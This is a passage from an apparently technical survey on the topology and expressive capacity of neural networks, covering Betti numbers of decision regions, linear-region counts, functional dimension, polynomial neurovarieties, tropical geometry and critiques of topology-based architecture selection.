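The next table applies these formulas to networks with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The last column gives the upper bound on pieces for a network with the same total number of neurons in a single hidden layer.

| Hidden layers of 8 | Neurons | Pieces | Holes | Most pieces with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 6 | 137 |
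| 3 | 24 | 216 | 168 | 301 |
| 4 | 32 | 3,168 | 2,976 | 529 |
| 5 | 40 | 49,536 | 48,768 | 821 |

Up to three layers, the construction stays below the limit for a single layer, so it proves no advantage for depth. At four layers it produces about six times that limit. The larger number of parameters per neuron in deep networks does not account for the difference, because a network with one hidden layer and the same 249 parameters as the four-layer network has 62 neurons and at most 1,954 pieces.

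With three inputs, each ring becomes a tube, and further neurons in the last layer add hollow shells around other points. Three folding layers of 12 neurons each and a last layer of 16 give 104,544 pieces, 2,976 tunnels and 95,232 cavities. A single layer of 52 neurons could draw at most 23,479 pieces.

For d inputs and n neurons in the last hidden layer, the number of pieces can reach the order of M^d × n. Since M is a product over the folding layers, it grows exponentially with depth. If the number of inputs is fixed, a network can reach any Betti numbers with a size proportional to the logarithm of their sum. Two hidden layers can also reach any Betti numbers if they are wide enough. For a fixed number of layers, however, the Betti numbers grow only polynomially with the width. For example, the number of pieces is at most of the order of P^d, where P is the product of all the widths.

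The same construction works for a recurrent network followed by one ordinary layer, because every folding layer can have the same weights. It also works for more than two classes, if the network divides each ring among the classes.

For four layers of eight neurons, these bounds place the maximum number of linear regions between 3,168 and 1,874,161. Counting the regions of a given network is also difficult in general. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region, so a fast general method for counting them is unlikely to exist. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and has extra regions otherwise.

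### Layers that are too narrow

Folding requires at least 2d neurons per layer, which is four in the plane. Narrower layers can make some shapes impossible at any depth. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements*, prove that in a ReLU network with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, every decision region is either empty or unbounded. They credit the result to Beise, Cruz and Schröder, and independently to Johnson and to Hanin and Sellke. A network with two inputs and two neurons per hidden layer therefore cannot draw a disk, however many layers it has.

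To see why, we can look at the output's peaks. If the region where the output exceeds some threshold had a bounded piece, the output would reach a peak somewhere inside it. We can replace ReLU with a function that multiplies negative numbers by a tiny positive factor instead of setting them to zero. A layer as wide as the input then sends different points to different points, after a small adjustment to the weights if necessary. (We can pad narrower layers with idle neurons.) The hidden layers together therefore map a small region around any point onto a full region around its image. The last layer applies a linear formula, which has no peak there, so the altered network has no peaks. We can make its output as close to the original's as we like. If the original had a bounded piece above the threshold, a close enough altered network would have a peak there too, so the original can't have such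 a piece.

The argument also works for tanh. Bianchini and Scarselli used a network with two neurons per layer for their exponential lower bound, so with two or more inputs that network must draw unbounded pieces, like stripes.

Grigsby and Lindsey show that a network with a single hidden layer and one more neuron than inputs can draw at most one bounded piece, except at special values of the threshold. So three neurons could enclose one of the two disks in Guss and Salakhutdinov's first dataset, but not both.

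### Widths that are enough

Lee and Ye (2023), in *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths*, construct a network that outputs 1 on the shape of the data and 0 beyond a short distance from it. They describe the shape as a set of convex blocks with other convex blocks removed. The first hidden layer has one neuron for each flat face of a block, and the second has one neuron for each block, which outputs 1 inside the block and 0 outside. The two neurons in the third layer indicate whether the input lies in a solid block and whether it lies in a removed one, and the output combines the two answers.

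If the shape is a box with separate rectangular blocks cut out of it, the widths follow from the Betti numbers. The second hidden layer needs as many neurons as the sum of the Betti numbers, and the first needs

2(d − 1 + β₀ + 2β₁ + 3β₂ + …).

For a shape in three dimensions with two pieces, two tunnels and three cavities, this comes to 2(2 + 2 + 4 + 9) = 34 neurons in the first layer and 7 in the second.

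The restriction to boxes matters because Betti numbers alone do not determine how many neurons a shape needs. Lee and Ye compare a triangle with a crown-shaped polygon. Both have one piece and no holes, but one hidden layer of three neurons can represent only the triangle, again because the shapes' corners differ.

Other recent bounds concern the shape of a network's output instead of its decision region. The simplest case in Beshkov's 2026 paper is a network that turns an interval into a loop. Its two outputs are tent-shaped functions of one input x. The first peaks at ½ and the second at −½, and each falls to zero at a distance of 1 from its peak. As x moves from −1.5 to 1.5, the outputs trace a triangle from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). Four neurons in the hidden layer are enough to do this.

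With d inputs and d + 1 overlapping tents, the same idea produces a d-dimensional sphere, up to stretching. A hidden layer of 3d + 2 neurons is enough, which is 8 for the surface of an ordinary ball. Gluing several such spheres at one point can produce any Betti numbers for an output in one piece, but it can use more neurons than necessary. For the Betti numbers of a hollow doughnut, (1, 2, 1), gluing takes layers of 16 and 7 neurons, while combining two loops, one for each direction around the doughnut, takes only 8 and 4. Beshkov conjectures that d + 1 hidden neurons are enough for the d-dimensional sphere and that no smaller network can produce it.

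### The maximum and the trained network

All these constructions use hand-chosen weights, and the regions they produce can be very odd. In the four-layer example, each ring is thinner than 1/1,500 of the side of the square, and the 3,168 pieces together cover less than 2% of its area. On evenly spread inputs, a classifier that assigned the whole square to the other class would therefore almost always agree with the network. A sample of a few thousand points would be far too coarse to reveal the rings, so a network could hardly learn to draw them from ordinary training data.

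Ergen and Grillo prove that every network with weights close enough to those in their construction has Betti numbers at least as large inside the unit square, so the example does not depend on one exact choice of weights. They do not show how much of weight space such networks occupy, and they leave the distribution of Betti numbers over the weights for further research. Gharesifard likewise describes the bound for smooth networks as a worst case over all weights, which need not reflect a typical trained network. For linear regions, at least, the average number is much lower than the maximum. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, quotes a result of Hanin and Rolnick that the average grows only as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs.

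Gradient descent can find simple versions of these networks. In 2023, Lee and Ye trained small networks on 1,600 grid points, labelled by whether they lay in a given shape. One shape was a pair of triangles, and the other was a hexagon with a pentagonal hole. For the hexagon, the eleven neurons of the first layer lined up with the eleven sides of the two polygons, as in the construction. Success depended heavily on the initial weights, because a random start can leave every neuron in a layer switched off for all inputs, and gradient descent cannot then switch them back on.

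## How large is the set of functions an architecture can compute?

The size of the set of functions an architecture can compute is usually estimated by its number of parameters. This is an overestimate, because many settings of the weights give the same function. Betti numbers and counts of linear regions instead measure how complicated a single function in the set can be.

### Rescaling and swapping neurons

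Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. The neuron's output is multiplied by that number, and the smaller or larger outgoing weights cancel the change. Each hidden neuron therefore gives a direction in parameter space along which the function stays the same. The network from the VC calculation, with two inputs, twelve hidden neurons and one output, has 49 parameters and twelve such directions, so small changes to its parameters can alter the function in at most 37 independent ways.

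Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. The twelve neurons can be ordered in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and a typical function of this network occurs in weight space at least once for each order. These copies lie apart, so they don't reduce the number of directions any further.

### Functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, turned this count of directions into a definition:

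1. Choose a setting of the weights and a finite batch of inputs.
2. Make a table with a row for each output on each input and a column for each parameter. Each entry is a derivative, which gives how fast that output changes when that parameter changes.
3. The rank of the table, meaning the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, is the batch functional dimension. It counts the independent ways in which a small change to the weights can alter the outputs on this batch.
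4. The functional dimension is the largest value that any finite batch gives.

Rescaling gives each hidden neuron one direction in parameter space along which the network's outputs do not change, so the rank is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Some settings of the weights reach this bound if the layers become narrower from input to output.

The functional dimension belongs to one setting of the weights, and it varies within an architecture. Grigsby and colleagues illustrate this with one input x and two hidden neurons, in a network that also applies ReLU to its output:

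F(x) = max(0, e·max(0, ax + b) + f·max(0, cx + d) + g).

There are seven parameters, so the bound is 5. If d = −1 and the other six parameters are 1, the output is 1 until x = −1, then rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and with slope 2 after that. Two bends, two slopes and the starting height describe this function, so the functional dimension is 5. If instead c = f = 1 and the other five parameters are −1, the output ReLU gives 0 until x = 2, and the output then rises with slope 1. One bend and one slope describe this function, so the functional dimension is only 2, and small changes in the other five directions in weight space leave the function unchanged.

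Neurons that stay off for all inputs always cause such a loss. If we draw the seven parameters at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, the output neuron is off for all inputs with probability at least 1/8. The corresponding lower bound shrinks quickly as layers get wider.

*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) compares this count with a local version of the VC dimension. The local version is roughly the largest number of inputs on which arbitrarily small changes to the weights can push the outputs up or down in every combination. For almost every setting of the weights, this number is at least the functional dimension. If the table has r independent rows, a small change to the weights can move the r corresponding outputs independently, which gives all 2^r combinations. Grigsby and Lindsey conjecture that the two numbers are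 equal.

The ordinary VC dimension can be much larger than the functional dimension. The 422-parameter network that stores labels in binary digits can label 1,000 points in every possible way, but its functional dimension is at most 422. If the conjecture is true, small changes around a typical setting of the weights can't produce this excess, so it must come from moving between distant settings.

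### Polynomial networks and neurovarieties

The set of functions a network can compute is much easier to describe if each hidden neuron raises the weighted sum of its inputs to a fixed power instead of applying a ReLU. The functions of a ReLU network have no short list of coordinates, but with fixed powers the output is a polynomial of known degree, and its coefficients specify a point in a finite-dimensional space. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) studies the set of all such points that an architecture can produce. The paper enlarges this set, where necessary, to the smallest set containing it that polynomial equations can describe, which leaves its dimension unchanged. It proposes that dimension as a precise measure of what the architecture can express. Later papers, such as *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*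 (2025), call the enlarged set a neurovariety.

A network with three inputs, two squaring hidden neurons, one output and no biases is small enough to work out by hand. It computes

F(x) = c₁(a·x)² + c₂(b·x)²,

where a and b are lists of three weights, so it has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 parameters. Multiplying out gives a quadratic form with six coefficients:

px₁² + qx₂² + rx₃² + 2sx₁x₂ + 2tx₁x₃ + 2ux₂x₃.

We can arrange these coefficients in a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix with rows (p, s, t), (s, q, u) and (t, u, r). Each hidden neuron contributes a matrix of rank at most 1, so the total has rank at most 2 and its determinant is zero:

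pqr + 2stu − pu² − qt² − rs² = 0.

Conversely, every symmetric matrix of rank at most 2 is a sum of two such contributions, so the equation describes the set exactly. The equation removes one of the six dimensions, so the neurovariety has dimension 5.

The eight parameters have thus lost three directions. Rescaling the two neurons accounts for two of them, since doubling a and dividing c₁ by 4 changes nothing. The last comes from a symmetry that ReLU lacks. Squares can be mixed, as in

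x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

and a rotation by any other angle works too. The general bound of Kileel and colleagues is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, or the number of coefficients if that is smaller. Here both are 6, so the bound misses the loss from mixing. With cubes instead of squares, the same architecture does reach dimension 6, in a space of ten coefficients.

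*Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the determinant to identify functions the network cannot compute. The squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂² + x₃², has a matrix with determinant 1, so no choice of weights gives this function. Every quadratic form the network can compute has a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 2, so there is a direction along which its value does not change. The region where the output lies above or below a threshold is therefore unbounded whenever it isn't empty, so it cannot be a ball.

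The VC dimension is closer to the number of coefficients than to the number of weights. Suppose the network labels an input plus when F is positive. F is a sum of six terms, each a coefficient times a number that depends only on the input, so every input gives a vector in six dimensions. For any seven inputs, we can therefore multiply the vectors by numbers, not all zero, so that they sum to zero, and we can choose the signs so that at least one multiplier is positive. The seven outputs, multiplied by the same numbers, then also sum to zero for every setting of the network. No setting can label the inputs with positive multipliers plus and the rest minus, because the sum would then be positive. So the VC dimension is at most 6, although the network has eight parameters. Warren's bound, applied to polynomials of degree 3 in eight weights, gives an upper bound of only 55.

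In a network of squaring neurons, adding neurons soon stops enlarging the set of functions the network can compute. Three such neurons, with 12 weights, can compute every quadratic form in three inputs, and each form has six coefficients. A hundred neurons have 400 weights and compute the same set, so the VC dimension is still at most 6.

The saving is proportionally smaller when the input is large. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and 100 squaring neurons, there are 78,500 weights, and the symmetric matrices of rank at most 100 form a set of dimension 73,450. The symmetries save even less for ReLU networks, which have no mixing. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 neurons and ten outputs has 25,720 parameters, and the upper bound on its functional dimension is 25,630. Accounting for rescaling therefore does almost nothing to tighten the vacuous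 bounds for large networks.

In deep polynomial networks, the order of the widths matters too. Kileel and colleagues prove that a deep enough network with d₀ ≥ 2 inputs cannot compute every polynomial of its degree if one layer has only 2d₀ − 2 neurons (four neurons for three inputs), however wide the other layers are. In their computations for two inputs and squaring neurons, the smallest architectures that can compute every polynomial widen towards the middle and then narrow, and they conjecture that this always happens.

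### From dimension to sample size

*Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research programme, neuroalgebraic geometry, that would translate other geometric properties of these sets into statements about learning. One such property is the degree, the number of points, including complex ones, at which a typical flat space of complementary dimension meets the set. The set in the two-neuron example has degree 3 because it is defined by a cubic equation, so a typical line meets it in three points.

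The dimension m and the degree d together limit the covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ε that can cover the set (or a bounded part of it). Its logarithm is at most of the order of

m log(d/ε) + C,

where C depends only on the surrounding space. The number of examples needed to find nearly the best function in the set grows with this logarithm. Marchetti and colleagues note that others have extended the covering bound to ReLU networks by approximating them with polynomial ones. This does link the geometry to generalisation, but in the same worst-case way as the VC dimension. It gives little for a network with 25,630 dimensions and a few thousand training images.

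Marchetti and colleagues also consider singular points, where the set has a corner or crosses itself. In the two-neuron example, these are the matrices of rank 0 or 1, which a single hidden neuron could compute. A singular point can be the closest point of the set to unusually many targets, and they suggest that this may steer training towards smaller networks. The effect depends on the architecture and on how distance is measured. It does not occur in the example if distance is the sum of squared differences between matrix entries, because the closest matrix to a target of rank 2 or 3 then always has rank 2.

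### ReLU networks as differences of maxima

Polynomial activations are rare in practice, but ReLU networks can also be described algebraically, using tropical arithmetic. In this arithmetic, the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and their "product" is their ordinary sum, so a tropical polynomial is a maximum of linear functions. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Naitzat and Lim, 2018) proves that the functions ReLU networks with integer weights can compute are exactly the differences P − Q of two tropical polynomials. Integer weights are a mild restriction, since we can approximate real weights by fractions and multiply out the denominators.

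The conversion goes layer by layer. A neuron that receives P − Q outputs

max(0, P − Q) = max(P, Q) − Q,

which is again a difference of two maxima. In a weighted sum, a term with a negative weight simply swaps its two parts. For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons might compute

F(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂),

which already has the right form. If it also applies ReLU to its output, the rule gives max(0, x₁, x₂) − max(0, x₂).

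We can now count the linear regions using a polygon. For each linear function inside a maximum, we plot its slopes as a point. The functions 0 and x₁ in the first maximum give a horizontal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the second maximum gives a vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Adding every point of one segment to every point of the other produces a square, whose four corners are the slopes of max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) in the four quadrants of the plane. F also bends along the two axes, so it has four linear regions too, one for each corner.

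With more neurons, the constants matter too. Adding a third neuron, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), turns the square into a hexagon with one more point, (1, 1), in its interior. If we raise or lower each point by the constant of its linear function, (1, 1) lies above the surface spanned by the six corners. The solid seen from above therefore has seven corners, and the three neurons cut the plane into seven regions, one for each corner. If we move the third line so that it passes through the crossing of the other two, (1, 1) drops onto the surface and one region disappears. Shapes built by adding segments in this way are called zonotopes, and Zhang, Naitzat and Lim build the polytopes of deeper networks from them.

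Their bound on linear regions is no better than the earlier product formula, but the split into P and Q gives a new bound on decision regions. Inside one linear region of P, the difference P − Q is concave, so the set where it is positive is convex and forms at most one piece. The positive class therefore has at most as many pieces as P has linear regions, and by the same argument the negative class has at most as many as Q. For example, in a single layer of 32 neurons in the plane, half with positive output weights and half with negative ones, P and Q each bend along 16 lines. Each has at most 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 regions, so neither class can have more than 137 pieces, compared with the 529 obtained by counting all the linear regions of the network.

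The split is not unique, because adding the same maximum to P and Q leaves their difference unchanged. The same function can therefore be written with different numbers of terms in P and Q, just as different weights can compute the same function.

### Functional dimension and test error

Functional dimension seems to be the only quantity in this section that anyone has compared directly with test error. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (*Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024) trained networks with three equally wide hidden layers on 6,000 MNIST images and tested them on 20,000 others. They computed the batch functional dimension on the training images while varying one condition at a time.

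| What increases | Test error | Batch functional dimension on the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Training time (width 30) | falls | falls |
| Noise added to the images (width 30) | rises | rises almost to the maximum |
| Random labels, from 0 to 4,500 (width 30) | rises from 8% to 73% | rises up to 500 random labels, then stays roughly level |
| Width, from 12 to 85 | falls from 10.1% to 5.8% | rises, but more and more slowly |

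The trained networks fitted their training images perfectly, so their test error equals their generalisation gap. In the first two rows, a lower dimension goes with a lower error. The evidence from random labels is weaker, although the increase was clearer in networks of width 50 and 60. In the last row, wider networks had a higher dimension but a lower test error, which contradicts the pattern. The batch functional dimension may therefore help compare networks of the same architecture, but it would rank these architectures in the wrong order.

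Bona-Pellissier and colleagues attribute the slowing growth of the dimension with width to the optimiser's tendency to find weights with low dimension. But the number of images also limits the dimension. The ten class probabilities add up to 1, so each image allows at most nine independent changes, and 6,000 images allow at most 54,000. The architecture's maximum exceeds 54,000 from width 60 onwards. The limit from the images explains only part of the slowdown, which begins at about width 25.

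The full functional dimension was a much worse predictor of generalisation. When estimated with random noise as input, it stayed at or slightly below its maximum of 25,630 for the networks of width 30 trained on random labels, whether their test error was 8% or 73%.

These are trends in small networks on one simple dataset, and Bona-Pellissier and colleagues say a formal link to the generalisation gap is still missing. In December 2024, Grigsby and Lindsey described generalisation bounds based on their local VC dimension as a goal for later work.

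Nobody seems to have compared the dimension or degree of neurovarieties with test error. Such a comparison could not explain the random-label results of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, because both quantities depend only on the architecture. The tropical polytopes depend on the trained weights, so their corners could in principle distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim did not try this, and for large networks it would be hard for the same reason that counting linear regions is hard.

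## Must a network match the topology of its data to generalise?

Functional dimension, neurovarieties and the largest Betti numbers describe an architecture without reference to any data. Guss and Salakhutdinov proposed measuring the Betti numbers of a dataset first and then choosing an architecture that can reproduce them. They argued that if an architecture cannot produce a decision region with the same topology as the data, "there is no hope of it ever generalizing to the true data".

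### What the theorem proves

Their theorem divides the input space into X⁺, where the positive examples lie, and X⁻, where the negative ones lie. It applies to any family of classifiers, such as all networks with one architecture, in which no member has a positive region with the same Betti numbers as X⁺. According to the theorem, every member of such a family misclassifies some set of points in X⁺.

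The last part is wrong. Suppose X⁺ is a disk and a classifier's positive region is this disk plus a small separate piece. The region has two pieces instead of one, but it contains every positive point, so the classifier errs only on the negative points in the small piece. A family containing only this classifier meets the theorem's condition but not its conclusion.

The appendix gives a weaker version that allows errors in either class. A classifier that labels every point correctly has exactly X⁺ as its positive region, so one whose positive region has different Betti numbers must mislabel at least one point. That may be the only point it mislabels. Suppose X⁺ is a disk with one point missing, and a classifier labels the whole disk positive. The Betti numbers differ because X⁺ has a hole and the full disk has none, but the classifier's error is zero if the data are spread smoothly over the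 disk.

The theorem also applies only if the two classes fill the whole input space. Real classes usually have a gap between them, and the decision boundary can run anywhere in it. *Topological Expressiveness of Neural Networks* (Leitão, 2021) gives a planar version of Beshkov's two doughnuts, with a circle for each class. A straight line separates the circles when they lie side by side but not when one lies inside the other, although the classes have the same Betti numbers in both cases.

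If the negative class closely surrounds the positive class, with only a thin margin between them, a perfect decision region must have at least as many pieces and holes as the positive class. It may also have extra ones in the margin.

### A ring with a cut

Most users of a classifier want low error rather than perfect accuracy, and topology matters much less for low error. Let the positive class be a ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2. Its area is π(2² − 1²) ≈ 9.42, and it has one piece and one hole. Suppose the classifier's positive region is the same ring with a straight cut, 0.001 wide, from the inner edge to the outer edge. This region is C-shaped and has no hole.

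The cut is 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, so it removes about 0.001 from the ring's area of 9.42. If the positive examples are spread evenly, the classifier misclassifies about one in ten thousand of them. A test set with 10,000 positive examples would contain one error on average, and about a third of such test sets would contain none. We can make the cut as thin as we like, so a mismatch in Betti numbers does not imply any minimum error. Matching Betti numbers don't guarantee a low error either. A classifier whose positive region is a ring of the same size centred ten units away has the right Betti numbers but misclassifies every positive example.

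The same can be true of a whole architecture. A ReLU network with two inputs and no layer wider than two neurons cannot produce a ring-shaped decision region, because its decision regions are unbounded. But Lee and Ye cite results that networks only as wide as their input can, if deep enough, approximate some classes of functions on a bounded domain with arbitrarily small average error. Where these results apply, a narrow network could produce almost the right region, with its unavoidable mistakes confined to thin channels.

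The theorem also has little to do with the generalisation gap. A network too small for the shape of its data gets training examples wrong as well as new ones, so its gap can be small. At best, matching Betti numbers gives a minimum network size. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels were far larger than any such minimum and had a large gap.

### The planar experiments

Guss and Salakhutdinov also trained networks, and these experiments show that topology matters in practice more convincingly than the theorem does. They sampled 5,000 points at a time from arrangements of disks and rings in the plane. The simplest dataset had one piece and no holes, and the most complicated had 30 pieces and 30 holes. They made the pieces and holes roughly similar in size and left a margin between the classes to make training easier.

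The ReLU networks had one to six layers, with between 1 and 500 neurons in the first layer. The width of the first layer was varied because each of its neurons contributes one straight line, and the later layers build the decision region from these lines. Each architecture was trained from 100 random starting points.

For each dataset, they found a threshold width for the first layer, which they call a topological phase transition. Networks narrower than this did not learn the data even in the best of the 100 runs. For example, three-layer networks needed at least four neurons in the first layer to learn a dataset with two pieces and one hole. At the threshold, training took longer for data with larger Betti numbers. Above it, wider networks learned the same data faster.

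The thresholds are hard to interpret because the later layers had as many neurons as the data had pieces, so a change of dataset often changed the architecture too. For the dataset with two pieces, every layer after the first had only two neurons. A threshold measured with such narrow layers may not hold for networks of more usual proportions.

### Conjectures about pieces and holes

Guss and Salakhutdinov trained networks with one to four layers and up to 30 neurons in the first layer, then estimated how often each architecture reproduced the Betti numbers of its data. The results led them to conjecture that the largest number of pieces grows at least as fast as h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer and ℓ is the number of layers. Ergen and Grillo later proved this conjecture.

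Guss and Salakhutdinov then inferred that the threshold width is at least

C × β₀^(1/ℓ),

where β₀ is the number of pieces in the data and C is a constant. The inference runs in the wrong direction. If a network of width h can draw at least c × h^ℓ pieces, then a width of the order of β₀^(1/ℓ) is enough. To show that this width is necessary, we would need an upper limit on the number of pieces. For one layer in the plane, counting lines gives a limit of 1 + h + h(h − 1)/2, which is 29 for seven neurons and 37 for eight. So 30 pieces need at least eight neurons, and this limit grows only like the square root of β₀, not like β₀ itself.

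They wrongly suggested that the largest number of holes approaches the number of inputs, which is two in the plane, as layers are added. In Ergen and Grillo's construction, the number of holes grows without limit as the network gets deeper. The plot behind the suggestion covered only data with one or two holes, so it could not have shown a larger number.

### The selection rule

The rule for choosing an architecture has three steps:

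1. Compute the persistent homology of the data.
2. Choose a threshold ε, and count only the pieces and holes whose bars are longer than ε.
3. Estimate the width of the first layer as C × β₁ × β₀^(1/ℓ) + 2, where β₁ is the number of holes.

Guss and Salakhutdinov based the formula on the inferred bound above and on the smallest single-layer networks that reproduced the Betti numbers of their artificial datasets. As printed, it cannot be right for data without holes, because β₁ = 0 gives an estimate of two neurons however many separate pieces the data has. Two neurons cannot enclose even one disk, so the formula fails on their first example, which consists of two disks.

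They tried the rule on four datasets from OpenML, a public collection, some with more than two inputs, and report that the error at the suggested width was close to zero every time. This is weak support, since any large enough width would also give a low error. If ε is too small, the rule counts noise as holes and suggests a network that is larger than necessary but still learns. If ε is too large, the network may be too small. They also mention failures in which the choice of ε greatly changed the suggested width, and call for a better way to choose ε.

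### Estimating the shape of real data

Guss and Salakhutdinov knew the Betti numbers of their artificial datasets because they had drawn the shapes themselves. Nobody knows them in advance for datasets of photographs. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) still describes the topology of MNIST, probably the most studied image dataset, as unknown.

Guss and Salakhutdinov tried to estimate the topology of CIFAR-10. Their software could not handle 3,072 dimensions, so they first placed the images in three dimensions with locally linear embedding, a method that tries to preserve how each point relates to its nearest neighbours. They then took 1,000 images of cars and linked them up at every scale. The result had 20,833,750 points, pairs and triangles, and the calculation took about 13 minutes in all. (That total is exactly what 500 points give, so the sample may have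 been half as large as they state.)

The barcode showed several holes between scales 0.15 and 0.375, and one large loop from 0.625 to 0.82. A suggested explanation is that the holes come from pictures of cars at different angles, since a full turn brings a car back to the first view. The loop's bar has a length of 0.195, so it counts with a threshold ε of 0.1 but not with 0.2.

Reducing the data to three dimensions is a bigger worry. The argument is that an embedding with a small enough error roughly preserves the Betti numbers, but that holds only if the embedding keeps separate points separate and doesn't tear the shape. The handrail of a spiral staircase, for example, is a single curve with no hole, but seen from directly above it is a circle, which has one. Without knowing the original shape, we can't tell whether a hole in the reduced data was there before.

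Other researchers instead estimate the topology of the boundary between the classes, which avoids the problem of the two circles side by side. Leitão defines this boundary as the set of points equally far from the nearest examples of both classes. It is a straight line when the circles are side by side and a loop when one is inside the other. To sample the boundary, he scatters points at random and repeatedly moves each one to the plane midway between its nearest neighbours in the two classes.

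Ballester and colleagues describe a method by Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) that links each example to nearby examples of the opposite class, then links examples that share such a neighbour. The method may need a very large sample to recover the boundary between classes reliably, so Li and colleagues (2020) developed a way to choose a small number of informative examples to label. Both groups used their methods to select among models for simple datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Selecting among models is a more modest goal than predicting the right architecture from the data alone.

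### Classes that are linked

The two circles show that the position of the classes relative to each other can matter more than their Betti numbers. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study this with two rings in three-dimensional space, joined like links in a chain. Pulling the rings apart would not change their Betti numbers, but it would let a plane separate them.

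A ReLU network with three inputs and three neurons in every hidden layer provably cannot separate linked rings perfectly, however deep it is. An invertible weight matrix stretches or turns the space without letting the rings pass through each other. A non-invertible one flattens the space onto a plane, a line or a point, where linked rings must cross. ReLU never reverses the order of two points along a coordinate, so it can press the rings together but cannot move one through the other. Once points from both rings land on the same spot, no later layer can tell them apart.

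One extra neuron per layer removes the obstacle, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A layer with a skip connection can compute |x| = x + 2 max(0, −x), which folds the space. Activation functions that fall and then rise, such as GELU, can also fold it.

Ren and Lim used 6,000 points from two thickened, linked rings and trained width-three networks from 30 random starts at each depth. The best plain ReLU network reached 92.8% accuracy on held-out points. GELU networks reached 100% in their best runs at several depths, and ReLU networks with skip connections did so at every depth from three to eight. The theorem only rules out 100%, so it doesn't explain why plain ReLU stopped near 93%. That figure also depends on the training, and Ren and Lim describe it as a ceiling under their procedure.

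They then linked pairs of spheres in five dimensions and placed several separate pairs side by side. The table gives the best percentage accuracy over 100 random starts.

| Linked pairs | ReLU | ReLU with skip connections | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 |

With a single pair of linked spheres, plain ReLU networks lose very little accuracy, because they can confine their errors to the small area where the spheres link. With ten or more pairs, networks with skip connections do about as badly as plain ones, even though they can unlink the spheres. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the difficulty of training rather than from what the architecture can represent.

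Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, after reducing the images to the three directions in which they vary most. They searched each of the 45 pairs of classes eleven times, and found deer and dogs linked in 91% of the searches and frogs and ships in 18%. Among networks without skip connections, the best one with a folding activation function was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on deer and dogs than the best one without. On frogs and ships, the difference was 0.1 points.

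This fits Ren and Lim's theory, but the connection to topology is doubtful. Two loops can be linked only in three dimensions, because with a fourth we can always slide them apart. In the 3,072 dimensions of the original images, two closed shapes can be linked only if their dimensions add up to 3,071, but Ren and Lim assume that real data lie near shapes of low dimension. They call the evidence correlational and make no claim about links in the full space of images. Loops that look linked in the reduced data may only mean that two classes are close together.

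### Choosing architectures from topology since 2018

Later work has mostly given network sizes that are sufficient for data of a given shape. *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset* (2024) covers the data with polytopes, solids with flat faces, and sizes the first two hidden layers as Lee and Ye do. If the polytopes are prisms, the widths again follow from the Betti numbers. *A Theoretical Study of Neural Network Expressive Power via Manifold Topology* gives a sufficient size that depends on both the geometry and the topology of the data. *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (2025) recommends layers wider than the input when the classes are linked, which agrees with Ren and Lim.

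The experimental evidence on whether more holes make data harder to learn is less clear. *Topological Learning in Multi-Class Data Sets* (2023) repeats a patterned tile across the plane, so the exact number of holes is known. The accuracy of networks with three equally wide hidden layers fell as the number of holes rose, even though the layers also got wider. But each new tile also lengthens the boundary between the classes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the holes from the effect of the longer boundary.

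*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) studies networks in which each layer learns by predicting the activity of another. The dataset consisted of nine disks inside the nine holes of a surrounding region. All the networks had eight hidden layers, but the layers could be equally wide, grow, shrink or narrow in the middle. The paper reports training the models to at least 99.9% test accuracy, so the Betti numbers of the data did not single out one pattern of widths, even though they were known exactly.

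## How much of their possible complexity do trained networks use?

Guss and Salakhutdinov's rule chooses an architecture based on the most complicated decision region that architecture can represent. If training usually produces far simpler regions, we can learn little from that maximum about the networks people use.

### Linear regions before and after training

By the product formula, a ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons can have up to 529³ linear regions, or about 148 million. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, predicted that the same network with random weights has only about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and their counts matched the prediction. A single layer of 96 neurons has 4,657, so on average, arranging the neurons in three layers instead of one does not increase the number of regions.

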